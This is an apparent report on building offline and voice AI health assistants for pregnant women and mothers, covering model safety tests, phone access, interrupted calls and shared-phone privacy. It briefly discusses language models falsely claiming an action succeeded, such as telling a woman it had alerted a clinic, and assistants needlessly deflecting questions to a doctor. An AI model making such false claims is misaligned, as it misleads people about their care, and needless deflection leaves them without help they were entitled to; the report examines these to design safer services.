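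The 98 percent acceptance rate contrasts with the MAM-AI team's finding that a Gemma 4 model of this size gave harmful answers to 26 percent of Kenyan questions. Different graders could explain part of the gap. The tasks also differed, because the Kenyan questions were about treating patients, while HelpMum's assistant explains and refers but does not prescribe. A small model seems much safer when it does not have to choose a drug, though nobody has tested this directly.

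As with MAM-AI, looking up documents made little difference. The search found an acceptable passage for 74 of the 150 questions, and an AI judge compared Gemma's answers with and without it. Eleven answers improved, 52 were about as good, and four got worse because of the passage. Seven others were worse in some way, but the cause was unclear. The average scores barely changed.

In one of the four bad cases, someone asked which records to keep for a mother and her newborn, and the answer was about diet. In another, a woman with sudden weight gain, swelling and a headache got correct advice to seek urgent care, plus irrelevant advice about itching. One of the seven unclear cases could have been more serious. The retrieved passage said that itching at night during pregnancy needs prompt attention, but the answer advised the woman to mention it at her next visit. Better search would not have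 prevented this, because the model already had the right passage.

### Who owns a phone that can run it?

HelpMum tested the complete app on a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory. All nine offline requests succeeded, in a median of 14.3 seconds and a range of 10.5 to 25.5. The first word took a median of 8.6 seconds to appear. None of the nine requests used the document search, which took about another second in a separate test. The phone had only 1.4 to 2.1 GB of memory free when the model started, so other open apps could leave too little for the model.

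On a simulated phone with 4 GB of memory, Android shut Gemma down before it could answer. Qwen loaded but did not finish its first answer that used documents within ten minutes. The MAM-AI team had estimated, without testing, that 4 GB would be enough for the same small Gemma model. That estimate now looks optimistic.

Many of the women HelpMum wants to reach have no smartphone. In 2025, 49 percent of women and 59 percent of men in Nigeria owned one, according to figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported in MEXC's *Despite improvement, only 49% of women still own a smartphone in Nigeria* (2026). The Guardian Nigeria's *Users want long battery life devices* also cites GSMA, reporting that 40 percent of women and 29 percent of men use basic phones, which cannot run smartphone apps. Most women without a smartphone are probably poorer and have less schooling than those with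 one.

Cheaper smartphones may not solve this soon. Phone companies plan to pilot $40 models in Nigeria, Tanzania and four other African countries, but rising memory prices are making that price hard to reach, according to GSMA's *Pioneering Affordable Access in Africa* (2026). An offline assistant needs memory most, and a $40 phone is unlikely to have 6 GB. For now, it makes more sense to give a capable phone to a community health worker who visits many families than to expect each mother to have one.

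### Deflecting a nurse and deflecting a mother

Telling a nurse-midwife to "see a doctor" can be useless, because she may be the most qualified person within hours of travel. She can take a patient's blood pressure, look up a dose and notice when an answer doesn't fit what she sees. A mother alone at home can do little of this, but the same advice at least directs her to someone who can examine her, if she can get there.

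The MAM-AI figures allow a rough comparison. The new instructions removed 92 deflections and added nine potentially harmful answers, so they do more good than harm if a harmful answer is less than about ten times as bad as a deflection. If a nurse catches four in five harmful answers before acting on them, about two of the nine reach a patient and the limit rises to about 50 times, while for a mother who catches none it stays at about ten. The questions were about treatment from a clinician's point of view, so the numbers would differ for mothers' questions, but the nurse's ability to catch errors would still matter.

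MAM-AI's instructions would be unsafe in an app for mothers because they tell the model to address a clinician, leave out the cautions it would give a patient, and name drugs. HelpMum's rules forbid the assistant from diagnosing, prescribing individual treatment or changing a medicine.

Deflecting a mother's question can still harm her. If she asks what to eat or when her baby's next vaccine is due, the assistant should answer, especially if the clinic is a day away. Even when she needs to travel, it can tell her what to do on the way, such as keeping a newborn warm. A developer could reduce deflection for questions that need an explanation or advice on safe home care, while leaving treatment decisions to a clinician. To test this, the developer would have to score those questions separately from questions about treatment, since a single deflection rate would mix the harmful refusals with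 the sensible ones.

### Swelling and a headache, with no signal

A woman who is eight months pregnant opens the app at 10 a.m. in a village with no signal. She writes that her face and hands have been swollen since yesterday and that her head hurts. This is an E2 case, because it could be pre-eclampsia but the urgency is uncertain. Whether her sight is blurred would change the advice from "today" to "now". Asking costs her no credit offline, but each reply takes about 15 seconds, and she might put the phone down before answering. The assistant can build the question into the instruction:

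"Swelling with a headache in pregnancy can mean dangerous high blood pressure. Go to a clinic or hospital today and have it checked. If the headache is severe, your sight is blurred or you struggle to breathe, go now. This phone is offline. Nobody has seen your message, so do not wait for a call."

The app should then save her words, the time, her stage of pregnancy and the advice it gave. With her permission, it can also save a phone number where a nurse may call her. A short summary on the screen would help the nurse who examines her, as long as it covers only the problem. In one of HelpMum's tests, a woman with a headache and changes in her vision needed a brief referral note, but an irrelevant passage led the model to add details about body mass index.

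If the signal returns at 6 p.m., the app should send her case before any routine data, marked as eight hours old. A nurse who saw only "headache and swelling" might give advice about symptoms that have since changed. If she knows the message is from the morning, she can phone and first ask whether the woman has been to a clinic. The app can ask the woman the same thing and add her answer. Each case also needs its own number, so that if the app sends it twice, the nurse does not mistake it for two patients.

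HelpMum's app already stores conversations and technical records offline and sends them later. In tests, 46 of 47 confirmation checks showed that this had worked. If urgent cases failed at the same rate, about 21 in every 1,000 would go unconfirmed. And a confirmation means only that a server received the data, not that a nurse read it. The assistant should therefore claim no more than the software can confirm:

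| What the software can confirm | What the assistant can tell her |
|---|---|
| The case is on the phone | "I saved your message. Nobody has seen it." |
| Sending failed | "I could not send your message. Go to the clinic without waiting." |
| The server received it | "Your message has arrived, but no nurse has read it yet. Do not wait for one." |
| A nurse opened it | "A nurse has read your message. If you have not gone to the clinic, go now." |
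| A nurse replied | The nurse's own words |

A false claim such as "I have told the clinic" could be deadlier than a vague answer, because a woman who believes help is on the way has a reason to stay at home. Language models can easily make such claims. HelpMum's practice test marked a model down for claiming a success that had not happened, and it distinguished between actions the model had requested and those the software had rejected, failed to carry out or completed. Gemma's average of 2.67 out of 5 shows that it made mistakes on these tasks, but not how many of those mistakes were false claims. In the app itself, the model's only tool is the document search, so any claim that it has contacted a clinic would be false.

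The safest design would have ordinary software write the status line from its own records, with no input from the model. The line should stay on the screen and update when the status changes, so that a woman who looks again at 6 p.m. can see whether anyone has read what she wrote that morning.

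## After a dropped call or an interrupted answer

An app can keep a warning on the screen, but a woman on a phone call has only what she heard before the answer stopped. If she interrupted, she is still on the line, and what she says shows what she wants. If the network dropped the call, there is nobody to ask. She may also call back hours later, when her symptoms may have changed. Most tests of voice assistants cover only users who interrupt. Few of those tests check whether the conversation is in the right state afterward, according to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of such tests.

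### What the record contains and what the caller heard

Voice software generates speech much faster than a phone plays it. While a caller is hearing the first sentence, the server may already have generated the whole reply and saved it in the conversation record, which the model uses for its next answer. If playback stops at that point, the record contains advice she never heard.

*PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who interrupts a list of tourist attractions after the second one to ask, "How do I get there?" If the assistant has already generated a fourth attraction, it may give directions to the fourth instead of the second. Similarly, a woman who hears "rest and drink water" and says "OK" before hearing the advice to go to a hospital could appear to have agreed to go.

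In the researchers' solution, the user's device reports how much audio it has played. When the user interrupts, the software stops the reply and gives the model only the part that played. The assistant correctly identified what the user was referring to in 96.3 percent of 108 test cases, compared with 25.0 percent when the software only stopped the reply. The test covered interruptions by users in a web browser, not dropped calls.

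OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* describes a similar step, in which the service or the app removes unplayed audio from the record when a user interrupts. The guide describes this only for interruptions by speech, so developers should check what happens when the line drops. The service also cannot match words to audio precisely enough to end the transcript where the audio stopped, so a nurse who read the record later could not tell exactly which words the woman had heard.

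A basic phone cannot report what it has played, so the service has a record only of what it sent. The network may take several seconds to register that a caller has lost coverage. After a dropped call, it is safer to assume that the caller missed the last several seconds of audio.

### When the caller breaks in

*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 model configurations on 428 interruptions in simulated English calls, marking the text each caller had not heard. In one call, an assistant phones a disaster victim to arrange a home inspection. She interrupts to ask why she has to verify her case again, just before the assistant asks, "Am I speaking with Marisol Ortega?" If the record included that unheard question, the model might act as if she had confirmed her name. A good response explains why the check is needed, then asks for her case number, name and date of birth.

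In IHBench, the best configuration recovered well from 70 percent of interruptions and the worst from 40 percent. Many models had trouble carrying on, as they should have, when the caller only murmured "mm-hm". GPT models carried on correctly 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 68 percent for Gemini 2.5 models and 13 to 32 percent for the newer Gemini 3 line. This could be a serious problem for callers who keep saying "yes" to show that they are listening, as some people did in the Bangalore banking experiment. The tested models had an accurate record of where each reply had stopped, which a live service may lack.

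*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial voice agents would resume reading out five-item reports after an interruption. A simulated user interrupted each agent 20 times with a request to pause and 20 times with a question. The agents had instructions to resume afterward, and on average they did so 74 percent of the time after a pause and 49 percent of the time after a question.

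| Voice agent | Resumed after a pause | Information omitted | Resumed after a question | Information omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 6% | 55% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 43% | 70% | 66% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 8% | 30% | 61% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 78% | 0% | 80% |

Without Realtime 2, both averages would rise to 91 and 61 percent respectively. Resuming also did not guarantee a complete report. Gemini usually resumed after a pause but still left out about two items in five.

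Every agent answered the user's question. A woman who interrupts a list of danger signs to ask what the clinic charges could therefore get a good answer and never hear the remaining signs. Ordinary software could track which points are still to be delivered, much as FormBharo's software tracks its questions, and give the model the next one after each interruption.

IHBench and Joi-Bench-Task both used clear English and kept the line open. IHBench marks an assistant down for restarting after a murmur, and Joi-Bench-Task counts a full restart as a failure. Those penalties make sense for a long report, but repeating an interrupted emergency instruction is a sensible precaution.

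### When the line fails

A bad line can also make the assistant interrupt the caller. Voice systems usually treat silence as the end of a turn, and lost audio can sound like silence. Jiang, Fu and Zhu (2026), in *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice*, applied patterns of audio loss from real internet calls to recorded speech. A system that waited for half a second of silence spoke too soon in 46.0 percent of the tests. (FormBharo waits about 0.6 seconds.) Waiting 3.2 seconds eliminated these errors but raised the typical delay before a reply from 1.3 to 4.0 seconds. The researchers' own system, which waits longer when it detects lost audio, spoke too soon in 0.9 percent of the tests, with a typical delay of 1.8 seconds.

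The same researchers describe a volunteer who was planning a trip, hung up because of a bad connection, then reconnected and asked, "Where were we?" OpenAI's voice service had not kept the conversation and answered, "Nice to meet you!" The researchers' system, which stores conversations separately from the connection, offered to continue with the food recommendations. This is one person's experience, and the volunteer had to ask. A caller who does not know that the assistant can remember might start over or give up.

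In *Putting a Robot on a Phone Call*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) cut off a phone's internet access for 60 seconds during each of five browser calls to a robot. Each time, the system freed the line while the phone was offline and accepted a new call afterward. Zhang and Zhang did not test whether the conversation could resume. In a separate test, a new call received a message that belonged to the previous call. In a health service, the same fault could give one patient advice meant for another.

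Some calls drop because the voice service limits how long a connection can last, even when the network is working. Connections to Google's voice service last about ten minutes, and the session ends with the connection unless the developer has set up resumption, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*.

### How much of a call people hear

The best evidence on listening comes from Kilkari, an Indian government program that phones pregnant women and new mothers with a recorded health message each week. *Assessing exposure to Kilkari* (Bashingwa, Mohan and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the program's 2018 call records from 13 states. Listeners heard at least half of the message in about 48 percent of answered calls and at least three-quarters in 43 percent. The records do not show whether the shorter calls ended because the listener hung up or because the connection dropped.

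Most losses came early. 48 percent of calls reached the halfway point, and if calls had ended at a constant rate, only 33 percent would have reached three-quarters. Bashingwa and colleagues say a message lasts about two minutes, while *Can we design the next generation of digital health communication programs* gives an average of 75 seconds, so the halfway point comes after roughly 40 to 60 seconds.

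*The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* reports a more encouraging result from a trial in Madhya Pradesh. Of the 2,695 women assigned to receive Kilkari, 65 percent heard at least half of the total content of the calls they answered. This is a share of women rather than of calls, so the two results are compatible.

In case a call ends early, the first half of each Kilkari message contains all the essential information, including what the listener should do. Each message ends with a summary.

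### What to say first

When calls can drop, more callers hear advice that comes early in a reply. If a call has a 0.5 percent chance of dropping each second, the share of calls still connected after *t* seconds is 0.995 to the power *t*. Advice that ends five seconds into the reply reaches 97.5 percent of callers, and advice that ends at sixty seconds reaches 74 percent.

Suppose an assistant has a 6-second emergency instruction and 25 seconds of home-care advice. Giving the instruction first delays the advice by 6 seconds, so about 3 percent of the callers who would have heard the advice miss it. Giving the advice first delays the instruction by 25 seconds, so about 12 percent of the callers who would have heard the instruction miss it. The advice should therefore go first only if it is more than about four times as valuable as the instruction. In general, the parts with the most value per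 second should come first.

Here is the effect on a 54-second reply to a pregnant woman with a headache:

| Part of the reply | Length | Heard in full, reassurance first | Heard in full, instruction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If your sight is blurred or the headache is severe, go to hospital now." | 6 seconds | 76% (last) | 97% (first) |
| A headache alone does not show whether you are in danger | 8 seconds | 79% (third) | 93% (second) |
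| Why these symptoms matter | 15 seconds | 82% (second) | 86% (third) |
| Headaches are common, and rest and water may help | 25 seconds | 88% (first) | 76% (last) |

When the instruction comes first, 21 more women in every 100 hear it, and 12 fewer hear all of the home-care advice. The assistant also states its uncertainty before offering reassurance, so a woman who loses the call partway through is less likely to conclude that she is fine.

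Word order within a sentence matters too. "You do not need to go to hospital unless your sight is blurred" becomes false reassurance if the call drops after "hospital". "If your sight is blurred, go to hospital now" doesn't give false reassurance wherever it is cut off. Developers could cut off sample replies after each word and have a clinician look for versions that would wrongly reassure someone.

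When the assistant is answering a question, it can start with the instruction because the caller is already listening. If the assistant has phoned the user, it needs to give a short introduction first, as the Ugandan survey calls did. Any follow-up question should come after the instruction.

### Calling back

To resume a conversation, the service has to save it after every turn, separately from the connection. The record should include the woman's own words, her stage of pregnancy, any unanswered question, the advice still to give and how much audio the service had sent. A summary is not enough because it can omit an important fact, such as a symptom. When Jiang and colleagues condensed long conversations, 14.6 percent of answers were wrong because a summary had dropped a fact that was in the transcript.

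The service should record what it has done. The voice assistant in *Richard* (2026) can continue a task after the connection ends, but it does not automatically repeat an interrupted action that affects an outside system. A health service could likewise check whether an alert reached the nurse before sending another.

If the woman reported a danger sign, or was cut off while describing what might be one, the service should call her back immediately and alert a nurse at the same time, because the call may not reach her. In Kilkari's records, 66 percent of call attempts never reached the handset and another 17 percent went unanswered. Of the calls people eventually answered, half took one attempt, 76 percent took three or fewer, and 99.5 percent took nine or fewer. A woman whose call has just dropped may be easier to reach than the people in these records, or harder if her battery has died.

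Kilkari spreads its nine attempts over four days, which is far too slow for an emergency. A service could try immediately, then after one, five and fifteen minutes, while a nurse looks for another way to reach the woman. No study reviewed here has tested such a schedule. The reason an attempt failed can help a service decide when to try again. Kilkari's system records whether a phone was busy, switched off or out of coverage, according to *Analyzing and Predicting Low-Listenership Trends in a Large-Scale Mobile Health Program* (2023). A busy phone is worth trying again within a minute. If the phone is off, a text message will arrive when she turns it on, though she may need someone to read it to her.

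For routine advice, the service can wait to call until the user is likely to answer. People answered Kilkari's calls most often before 10 a.m. *Learning to Call* (2025) describes a field trial of software that learns the best time to call each woman. Even with repeated attempts, Kilkari fails to reach about 23 percent of the people enrolled.

The service should pay for the callback. In most countries, the caller pays and receiving a call is free. If the call dropped because the woman's credit ran out, she may be unable to ring again. A toll-free number would help, as would a line that returns missed calls, since many people already ring once and hang up to ask for a call back. The assistant can mention the callback after the urgent instruction, but should tell her not to wait for it if she needs to leave.

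Once the assistant has checked that it is speaking to the same person, it should repeat any urgent instruction, even if they probably heard it, because repeating it takes six seconds and they may have missed it. For routine advice, it can go back to the start of the point that was cut off.

A service should not treat broken calls as lack of interest. In 2018, Kilkari generally removed people who heard less than a quarter of every call for six weeks. *Optimising the reach of mobile health messaging programmes* reports that low listening and six weeks of unanswered calls were the main reasons for removal, and that only 39 percent of that year's new subscribers stayed in the program. Because the records do not separate dropped calls from hang-ups, the listening rule could remove the women with the worst connections.

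### When the caller returns hours later

None of these tests covers a patient who comes back after several hours. The closest study is *Souffleur*, in which Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) had 48 people discuss an everyday plan with a voice assistant, then interrupted them with a brief game. People almost always returned to the same topic, whether their phone showed a transcript or a short list of topics. This suggests that people can remember where they left off after a short break, but everyone had a screen and nobody was asking for medical help.

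After a longer gap, the assistant also has to decide which of its saved information is still true. The following rules are a starting point for clinicians to adjust, not tested thresholds:

| Saved information | What to do when she returns |
|---|---|
| Language and due date | Keep them, unless someone else may be using the phone |
| Stage of pregnancy | Work it out again from the due date, and near the end of pregnancy ask whether the baby has been born |
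| Bleeding, headache, breathing, the baby's movements | Ask again after any gap of more than a few minutes |
| Advice to go to a clinic | Ask whether she went and what the staff told her |

Suppose the woman with the headache calls again at 6 p.m. The assistant could say, "This morning you had a headache. If your sight is blurred now, go to hospital. Did you have your blood pressure checked today?" If she says the headache has gone but she has not had her blood pressure checked, the assistant should still tell her to have it checked, because pre-eclampsia can continue without a headache.

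## When several people use one phone

Saved histories, reminders and callbacks help a woman whose connection fails, but on a shared phone they can reveal her private information or mix up her case with someone else's. For example, if an assistant opens a second call with "This morning you had a headache" and her sister-in-law has picked up the phone, it reveals the woman's symptoms and may then record the sister-in-law's answers in the woman's history.

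### A menstrual-health chatbot in Lahore

Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Around Stigma*, tested a chatbot about a subject that many families in Pakistan do not discuss openly. They began with six workshops for 30 students at a public women's college in a poor, conservative part of Lahore. The students relied on cheap data packages that cover WhatsApp and a few other apps but not web searches. When they tried ChatGPT on a researcher's phone, most avoided speaking to it, and the rest spoke only to greet it.

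The team therefore built a text-based chatbot on WhatsApp. It uses GPT-4o and RAG to reply in no more than 120 words, drawing on a gynecologist's answers to common questions and myths. Thirteen students aged 18 to 22 exchanged 403 messages with it over two weeks. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and saw no harmful answers. In private, the students asked about pregnancy, urinary infections and other subjects that had not come up in the workshops.

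Six students had their own phones, and none of them archived or deleted anything. Another six shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister, and the researchers did not record the arrangement for the last student. Of the four who shared with their mother, one archived the chat, one deleted messages as soon as she had read them, one deleted the whole chat when the study ended, and one left it alone. The two who shared with a sister also left it alone. The three who did nothing explained that the only other person using the phone was a female relative, but the three who archived or deleted their chats also shared with a female relative. Designers therefore cannot infer how much privacy a woman wants from who shares her phone.

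The researchers added no privacy features, and WhatsApp limits what developers can add. Its built-in controls offer only partial protection. Archiving takes a chat off the main list, but anyone who opens the archive can read it. Deleting a chat removes it from the phone but leaves the service's own copy, and the next reply can still appear while someone else is holding the phone. Deleting also removes the advice, which matters little for a student's question about diet but more for a woman who may need a list of danger signs that night.

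Some students also worried about the people who would receive their messages. Two feared that their phone numbers would leak. Another asked who would read her questions and said she would adjust them to that person's gender. By contrast, the 18 women interviewed in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) worried mostly about companies and the government. A service can address that fear by deleting its own records, but the copy on a shared phone remains.

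### Why a lock rarely keeps relatives out

People had the students' habits before chatbots existed. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh who locked phones or apps, deleted content, used private modes or avoided some technology altogether. Their families expected them to share their phones and let relatives see what they did. Chakraborty and Garg (2025) found a similar conflict among married women in rural India, who avoided being visible online but shared their passwords.

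Locking a phone can arouse suspicion. *Sophistication with Limitation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 smartphone users from low-income communities in India. Twenty-two shared both their phone and its WhatsApp account with family. Twenty-six had a screen lock, but their relatives knew how to open it. Families sometimes asked women to remove their locks, while four young men locked individual apps and kept the codes secret.

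Ownership figures, such as the 49 percent of Nigerian women with a smartphone, overstate how many women can use a phone in private. One man in the Indian study described his phone as personal although his brothers used it for calls, and a 45-year-old woman said her children did not let her use the smartphone because she did not know how. A service that asks only "Do you own a phone?" will miss both arrangements. It could ask "Who else answers this phone or reads its messages?"

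### When a helper operates the assistant

Intermediated use means that one person operates a device for another. A daughter may type her mother's question, set up the app for her or explain the reply. In the Indian study, 23 of the 30 people relied on a helper to start using a smartphone and to keep learning. One man's manager had set up his phone and knew all his passwords. Many people could not use an assistant without such help, but the helper may be the person they most need privacy from.

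Even people who read well ask questions on behalf of others. One student in Lahore asked the chatbot about a friend's period pain. It suggested ibuprofen, and the student checked with her sister before passing on the advice. Another question was about someone over 40 who had started bleeding again after nine or ten months without a period. Since all the students were 22 or younger, either one of them was asking on behalf of an older woman or an older woman was using the phone. An assistant that assumed every message was about the phone's registered user would have added the older woman's bleeding to a 20-year-old's record.

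*Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (Orii, Cheruiyot and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-AI tablet app about contraception for young women in Kisumu. A woman uses it with headphones in the pharmacy's private room, and the pharmacist can help with the tablet and answer questions afterward. The team kept the app out of app stores partly because relatives who found it on a shared phone could conclude that a girl was sexually active.

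The researchers held workshops with 33 girls and women aged 15 to 24 and with 10 pharmacy staff. All 21 participants in the two older groups owned a phone, but only 4 of the 12 in the youngest group did. Younger participants also needed more help with the touchscreen, and they trusted the pharmacist to provide it.

In a role-play, however, a pharmacist asked a young client whether her religion allowed contraceptives, then pressed her for her boyfriend's contact details after she said she did not want him involved. If that pharmacist typed her answers into an assistant, the client might leave out whatever she did not want the pharmacist to know. Some girls avoid such conversations by sending a younger sibling or a motorcycle-taxi driver to buy emergency contraception. The driver cannot say how long ago the girl had sex, which affects whether the pill will work. Others go themselves but pretend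 to be buying for someone else.

An assistant that asks "Is this for you?" should still work well when the answer is false. It can ask "How old is the person who needs this?" and give the same advice whether the user says "I" or "my friend". If the user really is asking for someone else, the assistant can provide a short message to pass on, including the questions only that person can answer.

### Answers from the wrong person

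The SMS trial by Jones and colleagues required women to have access to a phone, but not to own one. On the second, third and fourth days after leaving the hospital, new mothers received yes-or-no questions about symptoms of problems such as infection and heavy bleeding. A woman who reported symptoms got a message urging her to go to the hospital. Anyone holding the phone could have answered. If a husband had wrongly guessed "no", his wife would not have received that message, and the trial would have recorded her as healthy.

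For symptoms that only the patient can feel, an assistant should treat a helper's "no" as "unknown" unless the helper has just asked the patient. But a helper's "yes" can be enough to act on. For example, if a husband reports that his wife is having a seizure, the assistant should tell him to get emergency care at once, without first asking to speak to her.

Mistaking one user for another can be more dangerous when the assistant has a memory. Suppose a profile in TRACE belongs to a woman who is 10 weeks pregnant, and her sister-in-law, who is 34 weeks pregnant, writes "the baby is not moving" from the same phone. Unless the sister-in-law mentions how far along she is, TRACE would go by the due date in the profile, apply its first-trimester rule and miss a possible emergency.

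A sensible precaution would be to let a stored profile raise the urgency of a case but not lower it until the user has confirmed whom the message is about. In this example, the assistant could ask "How many months pregnant is the person whose baby is not moving?" and, in the same message, advise going to a hospital now if she is past the sixth month. To avoid wasting messages, the assistant should ask about identity only at the start of a new conversation, when a message does not fit the profile, or when the profile would lower the urgency.

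If two women regularly use the same phone number, the service needs a separate record for each. Each could choose a nickname or a digit from 1 to 9, since a list of real names would show them who else had asked for advice.

### Messages and calls that reveal too much

The text "Your antenatal visit is tomorrow" reveals a pregnancy to anyone who sees the screen. In the Kenyan SMS trial, one group of women also received six messages about family planning, which could have caused trouble for a woman hiding contraception from her husband. A phone call leaves only a number and a time in the call log, but people nearby may hear it.

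Speech, the usual remedy for limited literacy, is less private than text in a crowded home. One of the Lahore students who shared a phone with her mother said she would hesitate to tell the chatbot her problems aloud. A man in the Indian study typed personal messages for the same reason, an option that a woman who cannot read or write does not have.

Repeated callbacks increase the risk that someone else answers. Suppose each attempt has a 30 percent chance of reaching the woman, a 20 percent chance of reaching someone else and a 50 percent chance of going unanswered. If the service tries up to four times and stops as soon as anyone answers, her chance of getting the call rises from 30 to 56 percent, but the chance that someone else gets it rises from 20 to nearly 38 percent. The service should still try again after a woman has described heavy bleeding, so its opening words need to be safe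 for anyone to hear.

Domestic violence calls for more caution. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian digital-rights group, quotes an account of women who were nervous about calling helplines from a shared family phone because the next user could find the number and call it back. MATRI replies to a report of violence with a helpline number, and both the woman's message and the number can remain in the chat. If a nurse then phones to check on her, the abuser may answer and learn that she asked for help.

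An assistant should not send a follow-up message or arrange a call about violence unless the woman has agreed to it and said how to reach her safely. It can give its advice during the conversation, since she has at least chosen when to have it. If she is also pregnant and bleeding, the service can call about the bleeding without mentioning its cause. The nurse can say only "She needs to be examined today", which is enough information for the family to act.

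Referring someone to a local person can be risky too. Some of the young women in Kisumu considered going to a pharmacy where nobody knew them. A community health worker may be the quickest help for a woman in labor, but a poor choice for a woman whose husband is the health worker's cousin. If a case can wait an hour, the assistant can offer to connect the user with a nurse from outside the area.

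### What each remedy costs

*Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Ahmed, Haque and colleagues, 2019) tested one way to keep some things private on a shared phone. It built on earlier research, including Ahmed's 2017 study of shared phones in Bangladesh, which suggested that people did not use separate accounts because they were awkward and because logging out before handing over the phone looked like distrust.

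The team made a photo app with two passwords and one login screen. One password opens the photos the owner is willing to share, and the other opens all of them. The two galleries look nearly the same, so a relative with the first password has little reason to suspect a second one exists.

Twenty-one people in Dhaka used the app for three weeks. They felt more confident about lending their phones, but had trouble remembering the passwords and feared typing the secret one in front of someone, though nobody did during the study. Husbands, boyfriends and parents often pressure women to reveal private data, so even a hidden gallery may not protect a woman whose husband suspects it exists. The app was in English, which suited these participants but would exclude many people with limited literacy.

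A health assistant could use simpler measures, but each has a cost for a woman who cannot read or who needs a helper:

| Remedy | What it prevents | If she cannot read | If she needs a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history on the phone | Relatives reading old messages | She cannot replay a voice note | The helper cannot show the advice to a nurse |
| Neutral sender name | Discovery at a glance | She may not recognize the sender either | The helper may delete the message as spam |
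| Spoken check of who is present | Private advice reaching a relative by mistake | She can answer aloud | The helper may answer for her |
| PIN | Others hearing her saved history | She can enter digits but may forget them | The helper will probably learn it |
| Safe time to call | Calls when the wrong person has the phone | She can agree on a time aloud | The helper has to be free then too |

Keeping the record on the server and as little as possible on the phone is a better compromise than storing no history at all. Without a record, the service couldn't resume a broken session or look up a woman's due date. With one, a woman who has lost her instructions could call and ask to hear them again. This works better on a phone line than on WhatsApp, where she may have to find the delete option herself.

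A PIN should protect only the saved record. A caller who has forgotten the PIN, or never had one, must still be able to report an emergency and get advice. A four-digit PIN is reasonable because most people with limited literacy can use number keys. But a helper who dials for the caller may also enter the PIN and so learn it, which means a PIN gives almost no protection to a woman who depends on her husband to place the call.

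Neutral names can make a service harder to trust. One of the Lahore students worried about the chatbot's unfamiliar number until another student reassured her. Neutral wording can also be less clear. Young women in Kisumu did not think "family planning" applied to them, so the team replaced it with "pregnancy prevention" throughout the app. That wording works in private but would be dangerous as the heading of a text message. A service could send "You have a new message from the health line" and give the details only when the woman calls. She would need a free number and someone to read her the text, or a ring she has learned to recognize as a request to call.

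Letting the woman choose a safe time to call is better than predicting one. Software that learns when someone usually answers the phone could learn when her husband is at home. A time she chose last month may have become unsafe, so every call should still start with a check.

The wording of that check matters, because some people say "yes" to whatever a recording asks, as in the Bangalore banking experiment. If a woman with this habit hears "Are you alone?", her "yes" will release private information whoever is in the room. "Could anyone else hear this call?" is safer, because an automatic "yes" makes the assistant more careful. A callback could begin like this:

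"Hello, this is the health line. Could anyone else hear this call? Please say yes or no."

If the answer is "yes", the assistant can offer to call at another time, or give only an urgent instruction that does not reveal why it called. This protects a woman from a relative who picks up by chance. An abuser can say "no", so the service should not call about violence without her agreement.

A woman who needs a helper to dial can still have some privacy if the helper hands her the phone. With the phone against her ear and the loudspeaker off, she can hear "Are you bleeding?" and say "yes" without the helper knowing the question. The assistant should tell the helper at the start, "Please give her the phone now and let her listen alone." If she cannot hear well or does not understand the language, the helper has to stay on the call, and the assistant should leave questions about violence and contraception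 for a clinic visit, where a nurse can ask the helper to wait outside.

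## Testing an assistant with the people who will use it

"Could anyone else hear this call?" protects a woman only if she understands the question and the software understands her answer. A developer who tests the wording and the speech recognition separately could still miss a failure in the call as a whole. Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, therefore proposes testing the whole chain, from what a patient says to what the patient understands and does. He divides it into six domains, shown here with invented examples of failure:

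| Domain | How a call could fail |
|---|---|
| Recognizing speech that matters clinically | The software misses "not" in "the bleeding has not stopped" |
| Preserving the intended meaning | The translation turns a hot wound into hot weather |
| Fitting local care | The assistant recommends a medicine that no local clinic stocks |
| Recognizing risk and reaching a human | The assistant alerts a nurse who went home at 9 p.m. |
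| Understanding by ear and being able to act | The patient understands "go to hospital" but cannot pay for the trip |
| Governance, which cuts across the others | Nobody has the job of reviewing missed emergencies |

Before testing, the developer specifies what the assistant is for, and clinicians decide which failures are critical. The developer then collects evidence in each domain, and a critical failure in any domain blocks the launch. Hussein gives the example of a hypothetical assistant that phones Somali-speaking patients after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a warning sign, which could be enough to stop its use. As with PROMPTS, high overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies when emergencies are rare.

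Hussein calls the framework "an untested conceptual proposal", so nobody knows whether assistants that pass are safer for patients. He also sets no universal thresholds, so each service must decide how much evidence is enough. Strict rules can also delay safe assistants that could help people. If each of six independent tests wrongly fails a safe assistant 5 percent of the time, about 26 percent of safe assistants will fail at least one.

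Dora is a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery. Before a trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital, seven Turkish-speaking adults in the UK assessed a recorded call between Dora and a volunteer, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. A session like this can catch confusing or rude wording before any patient hears it. But listening to someone else's call is easier than answering one, and people may be too polite to criticize what they hear.

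### The wish to please the researcher

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this politeness in Bangalore in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*. An interviewer showed 200 men the same music video on two identical phones and said that one phone used "my new player". Of these men, 103 preferred the video on that phone, 2.5 times as many as the 41 who preferred the other. The remaining 56 saw no difference.

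Half of the men were university students and half were auto-rickshaw drivers, most of whom had some high-school education. The bias was strongest when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator. In that group, 35 preferred her video and 7 preferred the other.

In a second experiment, the researchers made one video obviously worse, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. The table shows what the drivers chose.

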